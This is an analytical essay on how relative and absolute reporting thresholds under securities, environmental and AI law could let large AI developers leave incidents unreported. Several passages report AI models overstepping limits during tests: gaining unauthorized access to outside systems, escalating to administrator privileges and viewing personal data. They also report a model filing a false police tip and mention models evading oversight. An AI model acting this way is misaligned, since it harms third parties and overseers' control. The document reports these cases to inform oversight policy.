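# Relative and absolute reporting thresholds, and how the largest AI developers can escape scrutiny

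## How reporting thresholds work

A reporting threshold is the level at which a company must tell a regulator, its investors or the public about an event. Listed companies, for example, must disclose large losses, chemical plants must notify the authorities of spills, and banks must report computer failures to their supervisors. California, New York and Illinois also require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" involving those models.

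Regulators depend on such reports because the company is often the only party that saw what happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents and concluded that for most types of incident, the early signs are visible almost only to the developer, which also has the least incentive to report them. This problem became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reporting duties also seem to change what companies do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study by Kesari in which mandatory reporting of cyber incidents to state attorneys general lowered consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

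No regulator can read a report on every incident, and most incidents do little damage. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A threshold limits the number of reports, provided that it is set at a sensible level and stays there.

American banks must file a report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a business day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, so its real value has fallen. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and a threshold that kept pace with prices would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites a GAO count that law enforcement agencies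 accessed only about 5.4% of the reports between 2014 and 2023. The rest may still be useful, since nobody knows in advance which report an investigator will need. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators searched these reports 866,178 times a year on average over fiscal years 2023 to 2025. The case is fairly clear evidence that a low threshold is expensive, but much weaker evidence that it is useless.

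Missing reports are harder to notice than unnecessary ones, because nothing is filed. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. Kesari found that companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the gap saw a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches. Companies read thresholds closely, so the exact wording determines what they report to regulators.

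### Who must report, and which events

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a set value and scrutinizes cases above that value more than cases below it. Reporting laws use two thresholds. A coverage threshold decides which companies or models a rule applies to, and an event threshold decides which events a covered company must report.

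A pending American rule on cyber incidents separates the question of who must report from the question of which incidents they must report. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed one definition of a "covered entity" and another of a "covered cyber incident". The rule would cover any organization in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceeds a federal small-business size standard. CISA estimates that this includes more than 300,000 organizations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). Whether a covered organization must report an incident would depend on four impact criteria, including a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability and a serious effect on safety.

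Industry has criticized both the proposal's size criterion and its definition of a reportable incident. Many participants in CISA's 2026 public meetings wanted the size criterion removed altogether, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). Commenters also feared that the incident definition would flood the agency with low-impact reports, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). These complaints need different fixes, because raising the size standard would reduce the number of companies covered without changing which incidents the remaining companies must report.

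One practical advantage of coverage thresholds over event thresholds is that a company can usually tell whether it is covered before anything goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues list four kinds of quantity that lawmakers could use to set coverage thresholds for AI: properties of the developer, such as headcount; the cost of building a model; the model's performance in tests; and its impact, such as its number of commercial users. They stress that all such thresholds are imperfect, because most risks vary continuously and a threshold sets a single cutoff.

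### Relative and absolute thresholds

A relative event threshold, such as 5% of annual revenue or 10% of users, rises with the size of the company. An absolute threshold, such as $1 billion of damage, is the same for every company.

Let L be the loss an event causes, S the size of the company, r a share and a a fixed sum. Then:

- under a relative rule, the company reports when L ≥ rS;
- under an absolute rule, the company reports when L ≥ a.

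L and S can be in dollars, users or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

Many rules contain both tests, and the working threshold depends on whether "or" or "and" joins them. If the company must report when the loss reaches rS *or* a, the working threshold is the smaller of the two, min(rS, a). This is a lower-of rule. If the loss must reach rS *and* a, the working threshold is the larger of the two, max(rS, a).

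The relative threshold, rS, equals the absolute threshold, a, when a company's size, S, is a/r. The relative threshold is lower for companies smaller than this and higher for larger ones.

Take r = 5% and a = $1 million. The crossing point is $1 million ÷ 0.05, or $20 million of revenue. One company with revenue of $10 million and another with revenue of $10 billion fall on either side of it:

| Rule | Revenue of $10 million | Revenue of $10 billion |
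|---|---|---|
| Relative (5% of revenue) | $0.5 million | $500 million |
| Absolute ($1 million) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Joined with "or" (lower-of) | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Joined with "and" | $1 million | $500 million |

Suppose each company suffers a loss that its rivals would notice. The smaller company loses $700,000, or 7% of its revenue, which is reportable under the relative rule but not the absolute rule. The larger company loses $50 million, which is five times the smaller company's annual revenue but only 0.5% of its own, so the loss is reportable under the absolute rule but not the relative rule. Both losses are reportable under the lower-of rule. Neither is reportable under the "and" rule, because a loss must then meet both thresholds.

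As a company grows, the largest loss it can leave unreported under a purely relative rule rises in proportion to its revenue, with no upper limit. A lower-of rule prevents this by requiring companies of any size to report every loss at or above the absolute threshold, a.

The European Union has a lower-of rule with almost the same numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which covers cloud providers, search engines and other digital services, makes an incident reportable if the company's direct financial loss exceeds €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, "whichever is lower". The two limits are equal at €10 million of turnover, so the percentage has no effect for any larger company.

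Relative thresholds make sense for rules meant to protect a company's investors or its solvency, because a loss of $1 million can end a small company and barely affect a large one. They also spare small companies from rules written with large ones in mind. But when the harm falls on customers or strangers, the company's revenue doesn't measure how severe it was. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) addresses this problem for financial firms by adding an absolute threshold, "mainly targeted at larger financial entities", for incidents that affect many clients without exceeding the ordinary threshold.

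### Size lines and training compute

A fixed revenue line, such as the $500 million in California's AI law, is an absolute coverage threshold. It has the form S > c, where S is a company's size and c is the same for every company, so it exempts small companies until they grow past it. Under a relative event threshold, a company that doubles its revenue also doubles the loss it may leave unreported, so the largest companies can leave the largest losses unreported. The two are easy to confuse because both involve company size. A single law can contain both, in which case a company comes under the law because it is large and then reports little for the same reason.

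AI laws also set thresholds for models based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and developers can estimate it before training starts. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Like the revenue threshold, this is an absolute coverage threshold, and it doesn't affect how serious an event must be before the developer reports it.

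### Harm-based and precursor triggers

The formulas above require a loss to measure. An event threshold of that kind is a harm-based trigger, which means the company reports only once injury, death or damage has occurred. The EU's AI Act mostly works this way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests primarily on realized harm and leaves out near misses.

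A precursor trigger is an event threshold that is met when a listed kind of warning event occurs, whether or not it leads to harm. The idea comes from safety engineering. *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) defines accident precursors as events that must occur for an accident to happen. Engineers find many of them by studying near accidents, in which nobody was hurt but slightly different circumstances could have led to harm (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). In the best-known legal example, the World Health Organization's rules require governments to report even a single case of smallpox or SARS.

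Under a precursor trigger, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Under the California law, the theft is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The same law contains one precursor trigger. It applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Legislators chose this mixture deliberately. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

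Some rules fall between harm-based triggers and lists of reportable events. The EU regulation on digital services counts an incident that has caused *or is capable of causing* the specified loss, so L can be an estimate of what might have happened. This widens a harm-based trigger considerably, but the company still has to estimate how much harm was possible, which it wouldn't have to do for a listed event. It also has an incentive to make that estimate low.

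The case for precursor triggers is strongest where a developer can see the warning event but not its consequences. If weights are stolen, any harm will probably occur outside the developer's systems, so the developer may never find out whether a harm-based trigger has been met. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting before harm is justified when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to harm and the harm itself. Reporting near misses also gives investigators far more cases to learn from. By one estimate from healthcare, cited by Wei and Heim, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

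Those who would have to file the reports worry about the same ratio. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that overly broad definitions would bury serious signals and that voluntary sharing generally suits precursors better. Bommasani and colleagues, who have no such stake, also advise starting with a narrow set of reportable harms and widening it as evidence comes in.

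Voluntary reporting has had mixed results. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railroad program built on the same model attracted 23 of about 800 companies, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and guard their technical data, would behave like airlines. The worry about the volume of reports is a much stronger objection to an open-ended duty to report every near miss than to a duty to report a short list of events that should be rare at any developer, such as the theft of model weights.

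Whether reporting is compulsory and whether it covers warning events are thus separate choices for a jurisdiction, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national arrangements, scores them separately. The choice between harm and precursors also changes how company size can affect reporting. A precursor trigger that only names an event contains neither r nor S, so it applies equally to a company with $10 million of revenue and one with $10 billion. An absolute threshold also treats the two companies equally, but if it is set at $1 billion of damage, both can leave almost everything that happens before a catastrophe unreported.

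Securities, environmental, financial and AI regulators have tried most of these combinations, some for decades. Their experience can help determine which designs leave the most dangerous events at frontier AI developers unreported, and whether company size or the requirement of proven harm contributes more to the problem.

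## Materiality: what US listed companies must tell investors

Under American securities law, most disclosure questions depend on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The test contains no percentage, but investors judge a loss against the company's size, so materiality works much like a relative threshold.

Several of the largest AI developers are subject to this test. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been publicly traded for years, and Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

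### The test in the courts

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders needed to know before voting on the sale of their company. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to think it important to the vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered any fact a shareholder *might* find important, because it feared that companies worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia.

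*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks three times while it was holding them. Shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Court held that materiality depends on the probability of the event and its expected magnitude, weighed "in light of the totality of the company activity". The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) points out that people who study AI risk reason in much the same way.

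In principle, this lets the test cover warning events. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, and the developer puts the chance of a resulting $50 billion loss at 2%. The expected loss is $1 billion. Courts don't multiply the two this way, but the example illustrates the last part of the Court's formula. An expected loss of $1 billion can equal a year's income for one company and be negligible for another, so the same theft can be material only for the first.

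Matrixx Initiatives, which made a cold remedy called Zicam, did not tell investors about reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance, or any other single cutoff, the test of materiality. The reports were important to Matrixx's investors because Zicam produced about 70% of the company's sales. They would have mattered much less to investors in a drug company with a hundred products, even though the users' injuries would have been the same.

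A company does not have to disclose information just because it is material. In *Basic*, the Court noted that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. That duty usually comes from a specific form: the annual 10-K, the quarterly 10-Q, or the 8-K, which companies file when certain events occur, generally within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that some events on the 8-K list, such as bankruptcy, trigger a report automatically, while others do so only if the company judges them material. A material event that is not on the list can generally wait for the next quarterly or annual report, and the company must include it there only if one of that form's questions calls for it.

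### The 5% rule of thumb

Accountants have long used a shortcut: if an error changes a figure in the accounts by less than 5%, they presume that it is immaterial. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, addressed this habit in Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, issued in 1999. They accepted 5% as a first step and rejected it as a final answer. A company must also look at the circumstances, and a small error may be material if, for example, it:

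- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in a trend;
- conceals that the company missed analysts' forecasts;
- concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important;
- affects compliance with regulations or loan agreements;
- raises the pay of managers;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

The bulletin covers errors in financial statements, so it does not directly govern how a company reports a safety incident, but lawyers and courts borrow its reasoning when they judge other omissions. The result resembles a rule with two tests, either of which is enough. A fact is probably material if it moves the numbers by 5%, and it may be material for some other reason even if it doesn't. The second test reduces the effect of company size, but unlike the absolute part of a lower-of rule, it sets no fixed amount above which every company must report. Each company has to judge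 for itself whether a fact about its own business is material.

The table uses a loss of $500 million to show the effect of the percentage. The first company is invented. The other figures are net income for Microsoft's fiscal year to June 2025 and Alphabet's 2025 calendar year. The comparison ignores tax.

| Company | Annual income | $500 million as a share | Loss equal to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
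| Small listed AI company | $1 billion | 50% | $50 million |
| Microsoft | $101.8 billion | 0.49% | $5.1 billion |
| Alphabet | $132.2 billion | 0.38% | $6.6 billion |

The small company has lost half a year's income and could hardly avoid telling its investors, but Alphabet could lose the same amount a dozen times in a year without reaching 5% of its annual income.

Anthropic is a harder case because whether a loss looks material depends on which figure it is compared with. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly from accounting adjustments to convertible notes. A percentage of income means little when income is negative. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%,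 which implies an operating profit of about $1.8 billion. A $500 million loss would be 27% of that profit, 3% of the quarter's revenue and 0.03% of the company's market value of $1.5 trillion. A company that preferred not to disclose the loss would have some room to choose a figure that makes it look small.

### Cyber incidents and Form 8-K

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC adopted in 2023 for cyber incidents, is the closest thing in securities law to an AI incident rule. The SEC defined an incident as an unauthorized occurrence, accidental or deliberate, on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them.

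When a company discovers an incident, it decides for itself whether the incident is material. It must do so "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC set no fixed deadline. The SEC told companies to consider not only immediate costs but also harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations.

The four business days start only when the company concludes that the incident is material. Suppose it discovers a breach on Monday, March 2, 2026, investigates, and decides on Friday, March 20 that the breach is material. Its report is due on Thursday, March 26, which is 24 days after it discovered the breach. If it decides that the breach is immaterial, it never has to file under this item.

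The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company, whether actual or reasonably likely. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The SEC had proposed that companies also state whether data had been compromised and whether they had fixed the problem, but it dropped both requirements from the final rule. The US Attorney General can delay a report, initially for up to 30 days, if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

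Strauss and colleagues believe the rule has worked, making reports faster and more comparable. Their evidence is thin, because they cite the 2023 document in which the SEC adopted the rule, which could not have measured its results. Banking associations disagree and petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the item, partly because they believe publicity during an attack can help the attackers.

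The theft of model weights would count as a cyber incident under Item 1.05, because it takes information from the company's systems. A listed developer that judged the theft material would have to report it even if nobody had been hurt, which California's AI law does not require. Anthropic would find it hard to call such a theft immaterial because its business is its models, while Alphabet could do so more easily because of its income from search advertising.

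When a developer's model breaks into somebody else's computers, the intrusion endangers the victim's systems, though it may run through the developer's. On a plain reading, the developer therefore has nothing to report under Item 1.05 unless its own systems or data are also at risk. The victim might have to file if it is a listed company and considers the damage material.

The lack of an 8-K reporting an AI incident at Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft in the summer of 2026 therefore doesn't mean that none happened. Each company could lawfully have treated an incident as immaterial or as outside Item 1.05.

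### What companies report about AI

Strauss and colleagues collected the AI-related 8-K filings that companies made between November 1, 2022 and September 18, 2025. They found 7,856 filings from 1,741 companies. They could extract enough text from 7,440 of them to classify the tone with GPT-5 nano, a small language model from OpenAI:

| Tone | Filings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 66.6% |
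| Negative | 1,367 | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15.1% |

The filings were almost entirely about licensing deals, contracts for computing power, partnerships and financial results. Safety rarely came up. When companies did report the effects of AI, they mostly used Item 8.01, a voluntary category for news that fits nowhere else. Strauss and colleagues take this as a sign that companies are unsure which category such events belong in or when they become material.

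The study is good evidence that investors learn little about AI safety from 8-K filings, but weaker evidence that companies are hiding incidents. Contract announcements are naturally positive in tone, and a count of filings cannot show how many reportable incidents went unreported, because nobody has a list of the incidents. The tone labels also come from a single model.

The study does not show that being large makes companies report less, either. Amazon filed 14 of the reports, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9 for each of its two share classes. The average company in the data filed about 4.5, so each of the five filed at least twice the average. Together they account for less than 1% of the total because there are only five of them. The argument that materiality favors large companies rests on how the test works, and these counts neither support nor weaken it.

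Annual reports contain more about AI risk, though often in general terms. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis by the software company Arize AI, which found that 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their latest annual reports as of 2024. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies asking for more specific information.

### The proposal for an AI incident item

Strauss and colleagues propose adding an AI item to Form 8-K, modeled on Item 1.05. They define an AI incident as a development arising from the use of AI that has "a meaningful effect on the business". Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, an error that requires the company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A change to a model would not count without such an effect. They would also add a standing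 section on AI to the annual report, covering who oversees AI in the company, how the company tests its systems and which suppliers it relies on.

The proposal has practical advantages. Listed companies already have lawyers, auditors and internal procedures for deciding what is material, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. A dedicated item would also make AI incidents easier to find than under Item 8.01. But it would not lower the threshold, so companies could still choose not to disclose immaterial incidents.

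It would also miss many of the events that worry AI safety researchers. A model that deceives its developer during internal use may have no effect on customers or income for months. Strauss and colleagues partly anticipate this. The guidance they want the SEC to issue would have companies watch for warning signs such as unusual rates of harmful output, successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or changes to the safeguards themselves. These signs are close to precursor triggers, but they would start only an internal review, and public disclosure would still depend on materiality.

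The SEC could instead name particular events in the item, such as the theft of model weights, and require a report whenever one occurred, as it already does for bankruptcies. Or it could set a dollar threshold, as it has done for certain environmental proceedings. Strauss and colleagues regard triggers based on a model's technical capabilities as arbitrary and prefer ones based on effects that investors and courts already understand. This makes the item easier to apply, but it also makes the item depend on the company's own losses.

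### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's Form S-1, the registration statement a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, became public on October 26, 2026. About 69,800 of the filing's 240,000 words deal with risks, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

The filing also describes incidents in which, according to Radar Digital, four models gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests before their release. An outside partner's test environment had remained connected to the internet by mistake, and the unauthorized sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. In one, an early version of a model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator privileges on a third party's system, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified those affected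 and found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a frontier model by more than a month to better protect model weights from theft. It did not name the model or give the dates.

Other passages concern the company's ability to control its models. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic warned that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its safety research, so misaligned behavior could undermine that work. It added that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards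 "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

This is far more than most listed companies say about AI. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, was still unimpressed. In his reading, Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem to sound like a normal company.

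The filing is also a poor guide to what investors will learn from now on. Companies write these documents under unusual legal pressure, because buyers in an offering can sue the company over a material omission without proving that it meant to mislead them. Once listed, a company has no general duty to publish such incident reports as events occur.

Investors had heard about the incidents before the S-1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on July 30, almost three months earlier, the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic was then a private company, and no SEC form required it to report them.

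### Harm to outsiders

Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus covers the losses AI could cause Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. The register of AI harms he compiled with the charity Oxfam includes people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about such harms.

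The objection applies to the whole materiality test. Suppose an incident does harm H to outsiders, and the developer eventually pays a share k of it through damages, fines and lost business, for a loss of kH. Under the 5% rule of thumb, this loss is presumptively material when it is at least 5% of the developer's annual income S, or H ≥ 0.05S/k. If the developer pays a tenth of the harm, the small company in the earlier example reaches the threshold when outsiders have suffered $500 million of harm, and Alphabet reaches it at about $66 billion. Both figures rise when victims cannot identify the developer or cannot afford to sue, because k is smaller.

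The test can rank an event that is less harmful to the public above one that is more harmful. Anthropic told investors that security-related interruptions to its work could delay revenue and weaken its competitive position. By that measure, the month's delay in training may have been more important than the intrusions, although the delay made theft less likely and the intrusions affected other people's systems. According to ABC News, Philadelphia police officials said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. Such a tip could seriously harm an innocent person without visibly affecting a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

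A further problem with very large disasters is that shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A catastrophe that cost the world $10 trillion would cost Anthropic's shareholders at most about $1.5 trillion at the company's value when it listed. Anthropic warned in its filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so insurance might not make up the difference. Any loss on this scale would be material, but the limit on shareholders' losses can affect whether a company treats an earlier warning event as material. Under *Basic*, the company balances the small probability of a disaster against the size of the possible loss, and most of that loss would fall on people other than its shareholders.

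Defenders of materiality can reasonably reply that a company's loss includes lawsuits, investigations and damage to its reputation, any of which can be much larger than the initial cost of an incident. The SEC made this point when it adopted the cyber rule, and Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 says companies should not judge materiality by a percentage alone. Damage to reputation may matter especially for Anthropic, which presents itself as concerned with safety.

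Alphabet's history gives the reply some support. In 2018 the company found that a fault in Google+, its social network, had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users. It did not tell the public until *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story that October. Meanwhile, it told investors in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that they had plausibly alleged a material omission, even though Google+ contributed little to Alphabet's income. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million.

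So a fact about a minor product can be material even at a very large company. But shareholders obtained the settlement about six years after Alphabet found the fault, and only because a newspaper had discovered the fault. The sum was about 0.35% of Alphabet's income for 2024. A lawsuit of this kind can punish a company for silence, and the prospect of one probably makes some companies more open. It doesn't give a regulator timely notice of a dangerous event, which is the purpose of an incident report.

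### Private companies

None of these reporting duties applies to a company that stays private, however large it becomes. It still must not defraud its investors, but it doesn't have to file annual reports or 8-Ks.

In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress made it easier for companies to stay private. A company previously had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders of record, a rule that helped push Google and Facebook onto the stock market. The act raised the number to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" investors (people with high incomes or substantial wealth). Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and an investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. This coverage threshold is based on the number of owners, so a developer can raise billions of dollars without crossing it.

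OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private when Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, and Anthropic followed in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement in June but had not decided when to list. Submitting a confidential draft does not require a company to file 8-Ks, so OpenAI did not have to file one when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

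Some information about private developers can reach the market through listed companies that invest in them, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, but materiality limits how much. If a listed company owns a quarter of a private developer, its share of a $500 million loss at the developer is about $125 million. For comparison, that is roughly 0.1% of Microsoft's income.

Strauss and colleagues would close the gap by counting the people behind each investment vehicle, narrowing the exemption for employees and limiting how much a company can raise privately before it must register. They suggest a lifetime limit of $1 billion or 250 shareholders, which any frontier developer funded by outside investors would soon exceed. Once registered, these companies would follow the same disclosure rules as Alphabet and Microsoft, and would not have to disclose incidents too small to matter to their investors.

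## Environmental rules: court cases and chemical spills

Listed companies in the US must disclose some environmental fines that are far too small to matter to most investors. Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's instructions for annual and quarterly reports, requires this because it has a fixed dollar threshold as well as tests that scale with the company's size. Under the Superfund law, a company of any size must report a chemical spill once the amount released reaches a threshold in pounds that depends only on the chemical.

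### The tests in Item 103

Item 103 covers lawsuits and administrative cases, including any that a company knows a government is preparing. Companies may normally leave out routine litigation and claims for damages worth no more than 10% of their current assets (cash and whatever they expect to turn into cash within a year). They may not treat environmental cases as routine. Under the version that the SEC (2020) adopted, a company must describe an environmental case if any one of these conditions holds:

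- the case is material to its business or finances;
- the case is mainly a claim for damages, or could lead to penalties or other costs, and the amount exceeds 10% of current assets;
- a government is a party and the case could lead to a fine, unless the company reasonably believes that the fine will be less than $300,000.

A company may set its own threshold in place of the $300,000. It must consider that threshold reasonably designed to catch material cases, and disclose it in every annual and quarterly report. The threshold may not exceed $1 million or 1% of the company's current assets, whichever is less.

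The table applies these tests to two invented companies. The small one has current assets of $20 million and annual income of $2 million, and the large one has $100 billion and $50 billion. The first row uses the 5% rule of thumb for materiality.

| Test | Small company | Very large company |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality, at 5% of income | $100,000 | $2.5 billion |
| 10% of current assets | $2 million | $10 billion |
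| Government case, standard threshold | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Government case, highest figure the company may choose | $200,000 | $1 million |

As in any lower-of rule, the lowest threshold determines what a company must report. For the small company, that is probably materiality, while for the large company it is the fixed sum. Even the $1 million option is only 0.001% of the large company's current assets. The small company gains nothing by choosing its own figure, because 1% of its current assets is less than $300,000.

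The SEC's explanation of the rule differs slightly from the rule's text. According to the explanation, a company must report "in all cases" above the lesser of $1 million or 1% of current assets, which would lower the small company's threshold to $200,000. The text applies that limit only to a threshold the company has chosen.

The fixed sum applies only when a government brings the case, so a company's size can still keep large private claims below the reporting thresholds. Suppose a leak at the large company leads a state to seek a $1.5 million fine and residents to sue for $2 billion. The company must disclose the state's case, but the residents' claim falls below both relative thresholds, even though it is more than 1,000 times as large. The claim may still be material for other reasons, but Item 103 has no numerical test for that.

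### Where the fixed sum came from

The SEC wrote its first policy on environmental disclosure after pressure from the Natural Resources Defense Council. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Disclosure Rules* (2011), the group wanted investors to have the information to make socially responsible decisions. By the end of the 1970s, companies were reporting every environmental case that a government brought against them, however small.

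Companies found this reporting tiresome. In *Reporting of Environmental Proceedings and Future Environmental Expenses*, Johnson (1981) complained on behalf of the chemical maker Rohm and Haas that companies were reporting citations that cost nothing and required no action. He argued that the number of citations depended more on where a company had its plants than on how carefully it followed the law, because some local authorities issued citations for violations that others ignored. He put the cost to Rohm and Haas at only $2,000 a year, so he objected mainly that a long list of trivial cases could hide the serious ones.

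A few days later, the SEC proposed a threshold of $100,000 for government cases. This was stricter than the 10% test for any company with more than $1 million of current assets, but it relaxed the existing duty to report every government case. The SEC kept a separate test for these cases, rather than relying on materiality and the 10% test alone, because a fine can be evidence that a company has broken the law, regardless of its effect on the company's finances. Under the 10% test, a company with $1 billion of current assets could have left out a fine of $100 million unless it was material for some other reason.

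Before the SEC (1982) adopted the threshold, many companies asked to report only final penalties, because the outcome of a pending case is hard to predict. The SEC refused because later disclosure would be less useful to investors. It told companies to report a pending case unless they reasonably believed that the fine would be below $100,000. However, it did not require them to add similar cases together to see whether they reached the threshold. Under this test, a company facing fifty similar cases, each likely to end in a $90,000 fine, could leave out all of them, even though the fines would likely total $4.5 million.

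The SEC had considered asking for the number and total value of cases below the thresholds. Companies objected that this would bring back most of the paperwork, and the SEC dropped the idea. Investors therefore could not tell a company with no small cases from one with hundreds.

### The 2020 change

The SEC left the $100,000 threshold unchanged for 38 years. In 2019, its staff calculated that adjusting it for inflation would bring it to about $285,000, which the agency rounded up to $300,000.

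Many companies wanted the SEC to abandon the fixed sum. General Motors, Chevron and FedEx were among those that preferred a materiality test, and some commenters suggested linking the threshold to a company's market value. Two associations of electricity and gas companies proposed the *greater* of $1 million or whatever amount was material to the company. For the large company in the table, that would have been about $2.5 billion. The SEC set the upper limit at the *lesser* of $1 million or 1% of current assets, so the highest threshold the company can use for government cases is $1 million, about 1/2,500 of what the associations' proposal would have allowed.

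Investors including CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, warned by contrast that under a materiality test, large companies would probably disclose no environmental cases under Item 103. The SEC accepted that they might disclose less and gave this as its reason for the upper limit. It estimated that $1 million was about 0.01% of the average current assets of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and expected the rule to produce some immaterial disclosures. It thought this was acceptable because it is hard to judge whether even a small government fine is material.

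To estimate the effect, the SEC matched listed companies with the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) database of enforcement cases from 2009 to 2019. The table adds up the SEC's yearly counts. A company counts once for each year its total costs passed the threshold.

| Threshold | Companies above it, summed over 11 years |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 265 |
| $300,000 | 184 |
| Lesser of $1 million or 1% of current assets | 125 |

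If every company had chosen the highest threshold allowed, the number required to report would have fallen by 53%. ExxonMobil, for example, uses the $1 million threshold. These counts are only rough, because the SEC matched companies by name and missed many cases against subsidiaries. Its figures also include the cost of cleanup work and environmental projects, while Item 103's threshold applies to the fine.

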